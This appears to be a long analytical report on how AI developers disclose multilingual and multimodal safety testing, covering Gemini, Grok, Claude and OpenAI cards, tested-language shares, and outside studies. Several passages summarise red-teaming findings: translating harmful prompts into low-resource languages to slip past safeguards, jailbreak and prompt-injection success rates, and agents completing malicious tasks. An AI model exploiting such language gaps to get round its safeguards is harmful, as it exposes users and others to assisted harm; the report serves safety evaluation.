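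According to the same announcement, GPT-Live did not support video or screen sharing at launch, so users who wanted them needed an older voice mode. ChatGPT therefore still accepted live video during voice conversations, but the GPT-Live card's comparison scores for Advanced Voice Mode cover only speech.

GPT-Live can delegate harder tasks to OpenAI's other models. OpenAI tested it with delegation on, as customers would use it, and notes that delegated work reflects the safety training of the model that does it. If someone asks a difficult question in spoken Swahili, the response may therefore depend on how well two models handle Swahili and on the monitors that can interrupt the call.

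## Google's and xAI's model cards, 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind's Gemini cards have a separate row for multilingual safety, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's main 2026 cards do not. The row shows only the change from an older model and doesn't name the languages. For Grok 4.20, xAI named six languages and published an actual rate rather than a change, but it gave only one rate for all six.

### The five rows of the Gemini safety table

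Google DeepMind has used nearly the same safety table in its model cards since at least May 2025. The table covers only automated tests, and a short paragraph below it covers human red teaming.

| Row | What Google DeepMind measures | Better direction |
|---|---|---|
| Text to text safety | How often answers to written prompts break Google's content policies | Lower |
| Multilingual safety | The same, "across multiple languages" | Lower |
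| Image to text safety | The same, for prompts that include an image | Lower |
| Tone | How objective the model sounds, especially when it refuses | Higher |
| Unjustified refusals | How often the model declines borderline requests that it could have answered safely | Lower |

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists the policies behind the first three rows. They cover child sexual abuse, hate speech, dangerous content such as the promotion of suicide, harassment, sexually explicit material, and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus.

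The direction of the safety figures is easy to misread. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) explained that a decrease in a safety row meant the model broke the rules less often. The cards for Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro lack that note and introduce the figures as an "increase or decrease in performance". As a result, the biggest improvement in the Gemini 3 Pro table, a change of −10.4%, looks like a decline. Only colour still distinguishes improvements (green) from regressions (red), and it is lost in a black-and-white printout.

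The row for unjustified refusals was the most confusing, because Google DeepMind describes it as measuring the model's *ability* to respond to borderline prompts, and a higher score for an ability is normally better. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (September 2026) finally labels every row "Lower is better" or "Higher is better", and it labels unjustified refusals "Lower is better".

### What the table showed in five cards

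The changes below are in percentage points. The last row of Google DeepMind's May 2025 table shows how well the model followed instructions, so it has no figure for refusals.

| Model | Compared with | Text | Multilingual | Image | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (May 2025) | Gemini 1.5 Pro | −8.6 | −1.87 | −2.8 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | −10.4 | +0.2 | +3.1 | +3.7 |
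| Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −2.3 | −10.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Gemini 3 Pro | +0.10 | +0.11 | −0.33 | −0.08 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (September 2026) | Gemini 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0.0 | +1.1 |

The multilingual result got worse in all four Gemini 3 cards, though only very slightly in three of them. The text result improved in three of the four.

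The gap is widest for Gemini 3 Pro, whose text result improved by 10.4 points while its multilingual result worsened by 0.2. Google DeepMind may have concentrated its safety training on English, a practice the Frontier Model Forum describes as normal in the industry. Or Gemini 2.5 Pro may already have had so few violations in the multilingual test that there was little left to improve. The card doesn't give the starting rates, which would settle this.

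The May 2025 card shows a smaller divergence in its results for two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind compared both versions with the same older model, so subtracting one set of figures from the other gives the change between them. From the March version to the May version, violations fell by 1.6 points for text and 2.0 for images, but rose by 0.27 in the multilingual test.

Google DeepMind keeps revising its prompts and automated graders, and warns that the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. A reader therefore can't add the +0.2 for Gemini 3 Pro to the +0.11 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to get the total change since Gemini 2.5 Pro.

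### What a reader can't recover from "+0.11%"

The multilingual row for Gemini 3.1 Pro has no starting rate, so readers can't tell how large the relative increase in violations was. A rise from 0.10% to 0.21% of answers would more than double the rate, while a rise from 20% to 20.11% would barely change it.

Google DeepMind also reports the 0.11-point change without a number of prompts or a margin of error. If the true violation rate was about 5% and the two models' results were independent, it would have needed roughly 300,000 prompts per model to distinguish that change from chance. Comparing the models' answers prompt by prompt could reduce that number, but unless the test was very large, the figure is best read as no detectable change. This reading fits Google DeepMind's summary of the safety results for Gemini 3.1 Pro as consistent with those for its predecessor.

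The model card also doesn't list the languages tested, so readers can't identify the weakest one. If the test covered ten languages equally, a change of +0.11 could mean that all ten got very slightly worse, or that nine improved by 0.5 points and the tenth got worse by 5.6. Anthropic's overall rate for Fable 5.1 at least limits how bad the result for any one of its seven languages can be. A change alone sets no such limit, because a model could perform terribly in Burmese in both versions and show no change.

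Gemini 3 Pro's violation rate on the text test was 10.4 percentage points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Since a rate can't fall below zero, Gemini 2.5 Pro must have broken the policies in at least 10.4% of its answers. By the same reasoning, Gemini 3.8 Flash must have broken them in at least 5.4% of its answers on the multilingual test. These minimums apply only to Google's test prompts, as scored by its automated graders. Ordinary users would presumably see far fewer violations.

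Google DeepMind also has people review the content its graders flag. It reports that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or "not egregious", and marks some individual results the same way. This review is useful because one answer with instructions for a weapon is more serious than many mildly rude jokes. But it can't find violations the graders missed, and they may miss more in some languages than in others.

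### Gemini 3.8 Flash: a "slight" regression of 5.4 points

The September 2026 card has the largest deterioration in any safety row of the five tables. Google DeepMind writes that Gemini 3.8 Flash performs similarly to Gemini 3.7 Flash on safety and tone overall, but that safety in non-English languages "regressed slightly".

Google deserves credit for stating the regression in a sentence as well as in the table, but "slightly" is hard to defend when an increase of 5.4 points means 54 more violations per 1,000 answers. If Gemini 3.7 Flash had a violation rate of 2%, the rate nearly quadrupled, and if it had a rate of 20%, the rate rose by about a quarter. A few hundred prompts per model would normally be enough to rule out chance, and Google's test was probably larger.

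The sentence also gives the best available definition of the multilingual row. Google DeepMind treats the row here as a measure of non-English languages, although "multiple languages" could include English. The card doesn't state which of these languages got worse, or why.

Someone who saw only the text row would have concluded that Gemini 3.8 Flash was slightly safer than its predecessor. A pooled score could have hidden the problem almost as well. If one prompt in ten had come from the multilingual test and the rest from the text test, the combined violation rate would have risen by only 0.18 points. This is a strong argument for reporting multilingual results in a separate row, even one as vague as Google's.

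The severity of the additional violations is less clear. For Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind marked the multilingual change "non-egregious" in the table itself. The much larger change for Gemini 3.8 Flash has no such mark. Its card repeats word for word the earlier cards' general statement that losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious, so the statement may or may not reflect a new review of these failures.

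For its evaluation approach, the Gemini 3.8 Flash card refers to the Gemini 3.7 Flash card, which in turn refers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card. The Gemini 3 Pro card, which Google DeepMind used as the reference for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, lists automated tests, human and automated red teaming, and reviews before release, but it does not name any languages.

Google almost certainly knows more than this about individual languages. In a report on its responsible AI work, Google (2026) writes that it expands its models and products globally in phases to allow time for safety considerations in different languages and regions. That would be hard to do without some idea of which languages were ready.

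### Four inputs, two rows

All five cards list text, images, audio and video as inputs, but none of the five tables has a safety row for audio or video.

The technical report *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025) advertises the model family's ability to process up to three hours of video. The May 2025 model card reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.8% on Video-MME, a test of video understanding. A video can contain speech, pictures and writing at once, and someone could put a harmful request in any of them.

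The closest thing to a result is in the same card, where Google DeepMind described separate tests, run by evaluators outside the development team, in which an early version of the model had "low violation rates across modalities". Those modalities may well have included audio and video. This is a general mention, level 1 on the disclosure scale, and there is no such mention in the cards for Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

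In the Google DeepMind model card for Gemini 3 Pro, violations fell by 10.4 points between versions with text prompts but rose by 3.1 points with images. Audio and video results could also move in the opposite direction from text, so a model that behaves well in text may not do so when given the same words as audio.

Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro card names no language or modality for its tests of severe risks, which cover weapons, hacking, manipulation, AI research and misalignment. It refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework report for details. Language matters most for manipulation. On measures of changed beliefs, the model's odds of success were up to 3.6 times those of a non-AI baseline, and there is no particular reason to expect the same figure in Portuguese as in English.

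Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* fairly describes the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card as "thin" and its ordinary safety numbers as "a wash" compared with Gemini 3 Pro.

### Voice models without a safety table

Google DeepMind has separate cards for models built for speech, where readers would expect to find audio safety results. One of these, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), published in March, describes a model that takes audio, images, video and text and answers aloud. The card has no safety table and gives no safety results, even for text. It lists the types of evaluation carried out and the six content policies, then refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for risks. The safety table in that card covers text and images.

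The same card is quite informative about the model's capabilities, with results from three audio benchmarks. The model scored 95.9% on Big Bench Audio, a test of reasoning about recordings run by the firm Artificial Analysis. For another benchmark, on using software tools to book travel, Google DeepMind converted the prompts of a written test into speech. OpenAI had used this method on its written safety tests in 2024. Google DeepMind could do the same with its own text safety prompts, and with the multilingual ones, provided the synthetic speech was good enough in each language.

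Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) appeared in August and covers models for live translation and transcription. It has no content safety results either. It does warn that the translation model can fail to identify a language when speakers have non-native accents, switch languages quickly or use one of several similar languages. The warning is about quality, but in translation, quality problems can also be safety problems. A translator that refuses to pass on a threat isn't helping the person being threatened, and one that mistakes Urdu for Hindi in a hospital could do harm without breaking any content policy.

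Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists a newer card for Gemini 3.8 Audio, dated September 24. That card covers two live conversation models and two text-to-speech models. The index also shows that Google DeepMind updated its card for the Gemini 3.1 voice models in April, so the March version is not the latest.

### Gemini 4: Argon, Carbon and Neon

In October 2026, Google published a model card for Gemini 4 Argon along with the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The report runs to more than 90 pages, compared with nine for the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card.

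Google arranges the report by type of risk, with long sections on weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control. The chapter on safeguards against misuse has a section titled "Coverage Evaluations", with one part on hacking and another on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. "Coverage" may mean the range of harmful subjects that a safeguard catches, so the title alone doesn't show whether the evaluations covered different languages. The next section, on resistance to jailbreaks, is another place to check for information about languages.

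Two more Gemini 4 models followed within weeks. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the strongest of them on October 28, and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a cheaper one on November 18. A copy of Google DeepMind's index whose latest entry is from November 5 has a card for Argon but none for Carbon. Google may have published one elsewhere or added it later, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The copy is too old to show whether Neon has a card.

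According to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon*, a directory entry that draws on Google's developer pages, Neon accepts text, images, audio, video and PDF files. A PDF can contain typed text, scanned pages or both, so a safety result for typed prompts would not necessarily apply to PDFs.

Argon's results may not carry over to Carbon or Neon. The cards for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash are dated only 20 days apart, yet the newer model did clearly worse on multilingual safety.

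### xAI: six named languages and one rate

xAI is more specific about languages than Google. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated April 7, describes a refusal test of several thousand harmful requests in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. Each request is a single message, and a separate model judges whether Grok assisted or refused. xAI doesn't divide the result by language, so the test is at level 3, like Anthropic's.

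xAI first used the test for Grok 4 in 2025. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) shows that it used the test again that September. Keeping the same test makes it easier to compare models over time, which Google's revisions prevent. The disadvantage is that Grok 4.20 now scores so well that the test has little left to measure.

The rates below are for Grok 4.20 running as a single agent. They are shares of 1, and lower is better.

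| Test | Rate | Languages stated | Level for languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: violations | 0.00 | Six, named | 3 |
| The same with a jailbreak by the user: violations | 0.01 | None for the jailbreaks | 0 |
| The same with a jailbreak at system level: violations | 0.00 | None for the jailbreaks | 0 |
| Malicious tasks for agents (AgentHarm): violations | 0.30 | None | 0 |
| Instructions hidden in an agent's material (AgentDojo): successful attacks | 0.33 | None | 0 |

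The jailbreak tests seem to build on the same set of requests, so they probably cover the same six languages, but xAI doesn't confirm this.

A violation rate of 0.00 means the overall rate was below 0.5% before rounding, which limits how high the rate for any one language could have been. If xAI divided the prompts evenly, no language could have had a rate above 3%. If one language had only 5% of the prompts, its rate could have been nearly 10%.

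The card has no result for over-refusal, however. xAI writes that it trained Grok to avoid refusing sensitive or controversial questions, but its tables don't show whether this worked. A model that refused every request in Arabic would get a perfect score for Arabic on this test. Anthropic and Google both publish a measure of over-refusal next to their measure of harm, which makes a low violation rate easier to trust.

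The weakest results are for agents, where Grok carried out 30% of the malicious tasks even though xAI used no jailbreaks. xAI doesn't state a language for these tests, so the chat result in six languages can't be assumed to apply to an agent that reads a customer's email in Japanese.

xAI lists English, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi and Spanish as supported languages, followed by "etc." and "several dozen others with varying levels of capability". Its refusal test for Grok 4.20 covers all five named languages except Hindi. xAI and Anthropic both test in English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian. xAI also tests in Spanish and Japanese, while Anthropic also tests Claude in French, Hindi and Korean.

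### Images and voice in Grok

Grok 4.20 accepts text and images and produces text. On xAI's website and X, it can also use tools to generate images and analyse posted videos. xAI reports no refusal results for requests that contain an image or for the image and video tools, so every channel except text is at level 0.

Accuracy on FigQA, a test of interpreting figures from biology papers, rose from 0.29 for Grok 4 to 0.66 for Grok 4.20, which xAI attributes to multimodal training. xAI includes FigQA because this skill could help someone make a biological weapon. In response to its biology results, xAI uses filters that screen inputs for restricted chemical and biological knowledge, and it reports that they stop almost all direct requests. The model card doesn't show whether the filters also work when the request is in a photograph of a page.

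The Grok 4.20 card doesn't cover voice, since xAI doesn't list audio among the model's inputs. But xAI does have a voice product, Grok Voice Agent. It scored 92.9% in the Big Bench Audio results that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, about three points behind Google's model. Grok 4.20's refusal rate for typed requests doesn't show how Grok Voice Agent responds to spoken requests, in English or in any of the other five languages.

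## Advertised coverage compared with tested coverage

xAI names five languages that Grok 4.20 supports, and its refusal test includes four of them, or 80%. But xAI also advertises "several dozen others". If that means 36 more languages, including the other two in the test (Japanese and Russian), the figure falls to about 15%. Any comparison between what a company sells and what it has tested depends heavily on which advertised languages one counts, and companies advertise languages in several places and in different terms.

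### What it means to advertise a language

Anthropic translates Claude's menus into one set of languages, claims that the model understands a different set, and publishes performance scores for a third.

Anthropic's *How to use Claude in your preferred language* lists ten languages for Claude's menus and buttons on the web and desktop: English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish. On the same page, Anthropic tells users they can chat with Claude in any language, regardless of the menu language.

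Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for developers, makes the slightly narrower claim that Claude works in "most world languages" that use standard Unicode characters, the common system for encoding writing. Anthropic recommends that developers test Claude in the languages they need. It also publishes scores for 15 languages on Global MMLU, the translated knowledge test, each as a percentage of the same model's English score. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 99.8% in Spanish and 98.5% in Yoruba, its lowest. Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gets 87.0% in Yoruba, so if it answered 90% of the questions correctly in English, it would answer about 78% correctly in Yoruba.

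Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Swahili and Yoruba have a quality score but no translated menus. Russian has neither, although it is one of the seven languages in which Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's response to harmful requests.

Translated menus are weak evidence of how well a model handles a language, since a company can translate buttons and settings without changing how the model behaves. But someone who sees the whole product in Indonesian will reasonably assume that it works properly in Indonesian.

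OpenAI has a much longer list for ChatGPT. *How to change your language setting in ChatGPT* names 59 languages, or 60 with English, which is presumably omitted because it is the default. The article is about menus, but it is fair to treat the list as OpenAI's advertised coverage. OpenAI writes that ChatGPT "currently supports" these languages, and its safety card for GPT-Live links to the article for the languages ChatGPT supports. The list includes Amharic, Somali and Burmese but not Yoruba or Hausa, two of the African languages in which OpenAI tested GPT-4o's knowledge in 2024.

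The number of languages Google advertises for Gemini varies by feature. When the Gemini web app ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, Google offered it in "more than 40 languages", though that figure may well be out of date. In Gmail, Google lists eight languages for drafting emails with Gemini, but at least 20 for the Gemini side panel, including Arabic, Hebrew and Malay. An Arabic speaker may therefore be able to use the side panel in Arabic but not the drafting feature.

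Launch posts are less helpful. The main text of OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, names no supported languages. None of its score tables compares human languages, though one includes a score for transcribing sheet music for string quartets. OpenAI nevertheless advertised the model to Hindi speakers by publishing a version of the post partly in Hindi. In that version, most of the description of Astra's strengths is in Hindi, while most of the passage on cybersecurity is in English, as is OpenAI's admission that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The prices are also in English, so the translation may be unfinished.

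Anthropic's product page for its newest model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, doesn't name any supported languages. Its benchmark table covers robotics and protein design but has no multilingual test.

### Languages for speech

Voice modes often have their own language coverage, which is harder to find out. Anthropic gives Claude's voice mode a separate language setting, so the ten menu languages don't show which languages a user can speak to Claude in.

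According to Google's *Change Gemini's language*, the menu language affects which languages people can use when they talk to Gemini by saying "Hey Google" or pressing the microphone button. In Gemini Live, the spoken conversation mode, they can use any supported language regardless of that setting. Droid Life's *Gemini Live Will Soon Support More Than 40 Different Languages* reported on Google's plan to support more languages in Gemini Live.

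OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (July 8, 2026) reports that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation. It says OpenAI optimised the new voice model for popular languages but doesn't name them. OpenAI released the model to developers two months later. *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) advertises voices across "accents, dialects, and languages", again without a list, and promises more languages in the coming months.

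Developers can connect GPT-Live-1 to one of OpenAI's text models or to another company's model, which handles the harder requests. A clinic's phone line could run on two models from two companies. To find out whether anyone had tested the line in Portuguese, the clinic would have to check both companies' safety documents, and even then it would learn only whether each model had been tested on its own.

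### Calculating the tested share

Let *A* be the set of languages a company advertises for a product, and *T* the set of languages for which it has published a safety result. The tested share is

|*A* ∩ *T*| / |*A*|

which is the number of languages in both sets divided by the number advertised. A company can't raise its share by testing languages it doesn't advertise, but it can raise it by advertising fewer.

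One column of the table counts every language named in a safety test (level 3 or 4 on the disclosure scale), and another counts only languages with their own result (level 4).

| Product and advertised languages | Advertised | Of these, named in a safety test | Tested share | Share with a separate result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, supported languages (2023) | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, supported languages (2024) | 8 | 8 | 100% | 100% |
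| Grok 4.20, supported languages that xAI names (2026) | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0% |
| Claude, menu languages (2026) | 10 | 4 | 40% | 0% |
| Claude, languages with a quality score on the developer page (2026) | 15 | 6 | 40% | 0% |
| Claude, all languages in Global MMLU (2026) | 42 | 7 | 17% | 0% |

The Claude rows use the seven languages that Anthropic named for Fable 5.1. They don't apply to Haiku 5.5 or Fable 5.2, which may have been through different tests. Anthropic makes its language claims for Claude as a whole but reports safety results for individual models.

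Claude's two shares are both 40% by coincidence. The safety test includes four of the menu languages (English, French, Hindi and Korean). It also includes Arabic and Chinese, which are on the developer page. Anthropic clearly expects customers who use German, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish, since all six have translated menus and a quality score, but none of them is in the safety test.

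The zeros in the last column may make Anthropic's testing look worse than it was. *Section 8*, an outsider's summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a limited group in April 2026, reports "minimal differences" across the same seven languages. That model's harmless response rate was 97.84%, and most of its shortfall from an earlier model was in requests about illegal drugs. These results make it less likely that Fable 5.1 performs very poorly in one language despite its average. But Fable 5.1 is a later model with a lower overall rate, so readers would still need its own figures for each language to be sure.

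The tested share can't be calculated for Anthropic's broadest claim, because "any language" is not a definite number of languages. If it meant only 100 languages, the seven tested would be 7% of them.

ChatGPT's share is impossible to calculate because OpenAI names the advertised languages but doesn't name the languages of its safety tests in the body of its Astra card. This makes the tested set unknown rather than empty. Meta likewise names 12 supported languages for Llama 4 but not the languages of its safety tests. For Gemini, Google gives a rough count of supported languages and describes its safety test as covering "multiple languages", so neither set is clear.

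Anthropic and xAI together name nine languages they used in safety tests: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish. All nine are among the 60 on ChatGPT's list. If OpenAI tested exactly those nine, it would have tested 15% of its list. The other 51 languages include Bengali, Indonesian, Portuguese, Swahili and Urdu.

Even when both lists name their languages, they may not match. OpenAI lists "Chinese" for ChatGPT, while Anthropic specifies Mandarin for its safety test, so the first list could include Cantonese speakers whom the second leaves out. Writing systems cause a similar problem. Anthropic recommends that developers submit text in its native script because Claude does best with it, but many Hindi speakers type Hindi in Latin letters on their phones. A safety test in the usual Hindi script would count as Hindi in the formula, though it might not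 show how the model handles Hindi typed in Latin letters.

### Current products side by side

The table compares product claims with the main tests of harmful requests for one recent model from each company, plus OpenAI's voice model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models. A question mark means this report doesn't have the number, though the company may well have published it.

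| Product | Advertised languages | Languages in capability benchmarks | Named safety-test languages | Advertised inputs | Inputs with separate safety results | Disclosure level, languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | "Any language"; menus in 10 | 42 and 11, in two tests | 7 | Text, images; speech through voice mode | Text | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60 for ChatGPT | None named | None named | Text, images | Text, images | 0 |
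| GPT-Live-1 | "Most popular" ones, unnamed | ? | None named | Speech, images, files | Speech | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | More than 40 for the app in 2024 | ? | None named | Text, images, audio, video | Text, images | 1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 5 named, "several dozen others" | ? | 6 | Text, images | Text | 3 |

None of these companies both names the languages used in its safety tests and reports a separate result for every type of input it advertises. Anthropic and xAI name the languages, and OpenAI reports separate results for both of Astra's input types.

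Companies advertise image input much more concretely than language support. In June, Anthropic demonstrated Fable 5's vision with a recording of the model finishing the video game *Pokémon FireRed* using only screenshots. It also advertises that Fable 5.2 can read detailed images and PDFs. Customers can learn from these examples that the models handle images well, but not how they respond to harmful requests placed in images.

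OpenAI lets GPT-Live-1 users share images and files during a spoken conversation, but the scores in the safety card cover only speech. The card leaves unclear whether the model heard the recordings of real users or just read transcripts of them. In the launch post, OpenAI calls its new tests "audio-native", which suggests that the model heard the recordings.

### Weighting languages by use

Counting tested languages gives Icelandic and Spanish equal weight. Suppose a developer advertises 50 languages for a product and tests seven, which carry 80% of its traffic. The tested share is 14% by count and 80% by use. A critic could accurately quote the lower figure, and the developer the higher one.

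To calculate the share by use, add up the proportion of traffic in each language that is both advertised and tested:

Σ *u*(*l*), for every language *l* in *A* ∩ *T*

Here *u*(*l*) is the proportion of the product's traffic in language *l*. The share by use can't be lower than the share by count if the developer tests the seven languages with the most traffic, but it could be close to zero if the developer tests seven rarely used ones.

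The share by use is more informative about most people's everyday risk, because it gives the chance that a randomly chosen conversation is in a tested language. But it can make a serious problem look small. Suppose the model in the same invented product assists with 3% of harmful requests in the tested languages and 15% in the rest. If 1,000 harmful requests are split across languages in the same proportions as ordinary traffic, the model will assist with 24 of the 800 in tested languages and 30 of the 200 in the others. The untested languages would account for more than half the failures but only a fifth of the traffic.

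People who want to misuse a model can translate a request into whichever language works best, so a language with almost no regular users still matters if the model is unusually compliant in it. Low use may also result from poor quality. If a chatbot gives bad answers in Burmese, Burmese speakers will use it less, and weighting languages by use will then make Burmese seem less important to test.

OpenAI evidently tracks ChatGPT's most popular languages, since it optimised GPT-Live for some of them, but the launch post doesn't give their shares of use or break down its figure of 150 million weekly users of voice features by language. If 80% of those users spoke a tested language, as in the invented product, 30 million would not. A table of use by language would let outsiders calculate the real number, and OpenAI could group the least-used languages if privacy or commercial secrecy were a concern.

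Businesses can calculate the tested share by use from their own records, which gives them a more useful figure than any global share. An online shop whose customers write 90% of their messages in Indonesian and 10% in English would get a tested share of 10% for Fable 5.1, because Indonesian is not one of the seven languages Anthropic tested. A shop whose customers write only in French and English would get 100%.

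### Combinations of language and channel

A product that supports five languages and three channels has 15 language-channel pairs. Suppose its developer tests every language in text and every channel in English, as in this table.

| Language | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Arabic | Tested | – | – |
| Hindi | Tested | – | – |
| Spanish | Tested | – | – |
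| Swahili | Tested | – | – |

The developer could truthfully write that it had tested all five languages and all three channels, but it would have tested only seven of the 15 language-channel pairs, or 47%. The eight untested pairs are images and speech in every language except English.

For a product with *L* languages and *C* channels, testing every language in text and every channel in English covers *L* + *C* − 1 of the *L* × *C* pairs. The subtraction avoids counting English text twice. The proportion covered falls as the product adds languages or channels. ChatGPT's 60 languages and the same three channels make 180 pairs, so even a developer that tested all 60 languages in text would cover only 62 of them, or 34%. With seven languages tested in text, it would cover nine pairs, or 5%.

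Real use is even more complicated because people combine modalities. A ChatGPT user, for example, can upload a photo and ask about it aloud. Text, images and speech allow seven combinations of one or more input types, or 35 across five languages, without counting conversations that mix languages.

A full safety test for every combination of language and modality would be expensive, and probably not worth the money for the rarest ones. A developer could test all the common pairs and sample the others, choosing some because many people use them and some because the model is likely to do badly. If spoken Hindi and spoken Swahili both turned out about as safe as the text results suggested, readers would have more reason to trust estimates for similar pairs. But they could judge this only if the developer published which pairs it had sampled.

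Full results for a few language and modality pairs can be more useful than partial results for many. A company that sells a spoken assistant only in Hindi has one pair to test. A published result for spoken Hindi would be more useful to its customers than results for typed Hindi and spoken English combined.

### How the gap changed from 2023 to 2026

Only Meta has named enough languages over these years to track the share of advertised languages that were tested within one family of models. That share was 100% for Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, but it cannot be calculated for Llama 4. Meta now advertises about 140 languages for Muse Glimmer. If it tested only the eight languages of Llama 3.1, the share would be about 6%, but it may have tested many more.

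The number of languages that developers name in safety tests has grown since 2023. OpenAI named only English for GPT-4, while xAI named six languages in 2025 and Anthropic seven in 2026. DeepSeek ran a test in 50 languages in 2025. The number of advertised languages has grown faster at the companies with the broadest claims, and has reached 140 or more for some open-weight models. The gap between the two numbers has therefore probably widened, though DeepSeek is a clear exception, and better records of what each company advertised in 2023 could change this estimate.

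The models have also become much better in languages in which they were once barely usable. In the 2024 *Claude 3 Model Card*, Anthropic promised "improved fluency in non-English languages" but did not claim equal quality. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page had scores for five older models, and the current page has scores for four newer ones. Each score is a percentage of the same model's English score.

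| Language | Earlier page, lowest to highest | Current page, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 80.1–96.7% | 96.6–99.4% |
| Bengali | 72.9–95.2% | 95.4–99.2% |
| Swahili | 64.7–89.5% | 94.0–99.2% |
| Yoruba | 46.1–78.9% | 87.0–98.5% |

In Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba, the weakest current model scores higher than the strongest model on the earlier page. The two sets of scores come from different translations of the test, and the current models were run at the highest reasoning setting, so the exact differences in score are uncertain. The improvement in Yoruba is probably too large for these changes in testing to explain all of it.

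Anthropic advertises its models' performance in all four languages in the table, but the safety test for Fable 5.1 includes only one of them, Hindi. As with GPT-4o's gains in Hausa, the missing safety results matter more when a model's knowledge in a language improves.

The record is better for modalities than for languages, at least at OpenAI, which added separate safety results for images in 2023 and for speech in 2024. Google has made less progress. In both May 2025 and September 2026, its safety tables covered text and images but not audio or video.

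## Outside tests in languages and channels the documents leave out

Researchers and government institutes have tested many models in languages that the developers' documents don't name. Most found that models were less safe outside English, but the gap is usually much smaller than it was in 2023, and some models do worse in English. The gap tends to widen when someone attacks the model, and automated graders can miss part of it.

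### Smaller gaps than in 2023

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English prompts into low-resource languages. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), this raised the share of prompts that got past GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79%.

Recent results for plain requests are less dramatic. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a small version of Llama 3.1 gave no unsafe responses to 75 English prompts, but gave 35 unsafe responses to 375 prompts in five other languages (9.3%). The rates ranged from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali. None of those three is among the eight languages Meta supports for Llama 3.1, so the result fits Meta's warning about unsupported languages. With only 75 English prompts, the true English rate could be as high as 4%.

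Singapore's AI safety institute led a larger test with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The partners tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu (Vij, Chua and colleagues, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering jailbreaks, privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime, though some languages got only part of the set.

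Human annotators found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. The report doesn't identify which model got which score. Every language was within about 10 to 15 percentage points of English. The work ran until February 2025, so the models tested are now old.

English was not always the safest language. On privacy, it scored about 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 points below for the other. Averaging over types of harm can hide differences between languages, as averaging over languages can. French and English differed by only about one point overall, but both models scored 6 to 8 points higher in French on one set of privacy questions and 8 to 10 points higher in English on attacks.

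Safety can also differ between related languages. *Lost in Translation?* (2026) compared three models in six languages and found that safety held up well in Hindi and Marathi but less well in Kannada and Gujarati, where attacks on one of the models succeeded more than 45% of the time. Hindi is the only Indian language in Anthropic's main set of harmful requests, and these findings suggest that results in Hindi may overstate how safe a model is in other Indian languages.

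### Models that are less safe in English

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. Most were smaller, cheaper models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Running the 16 models at different randomness settings gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered 315 prompts ten times in each of ten languages: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, Italian, Javanese, Korean, Swahili, Thai and Vietnamese. This produced about 1.9 million responses.

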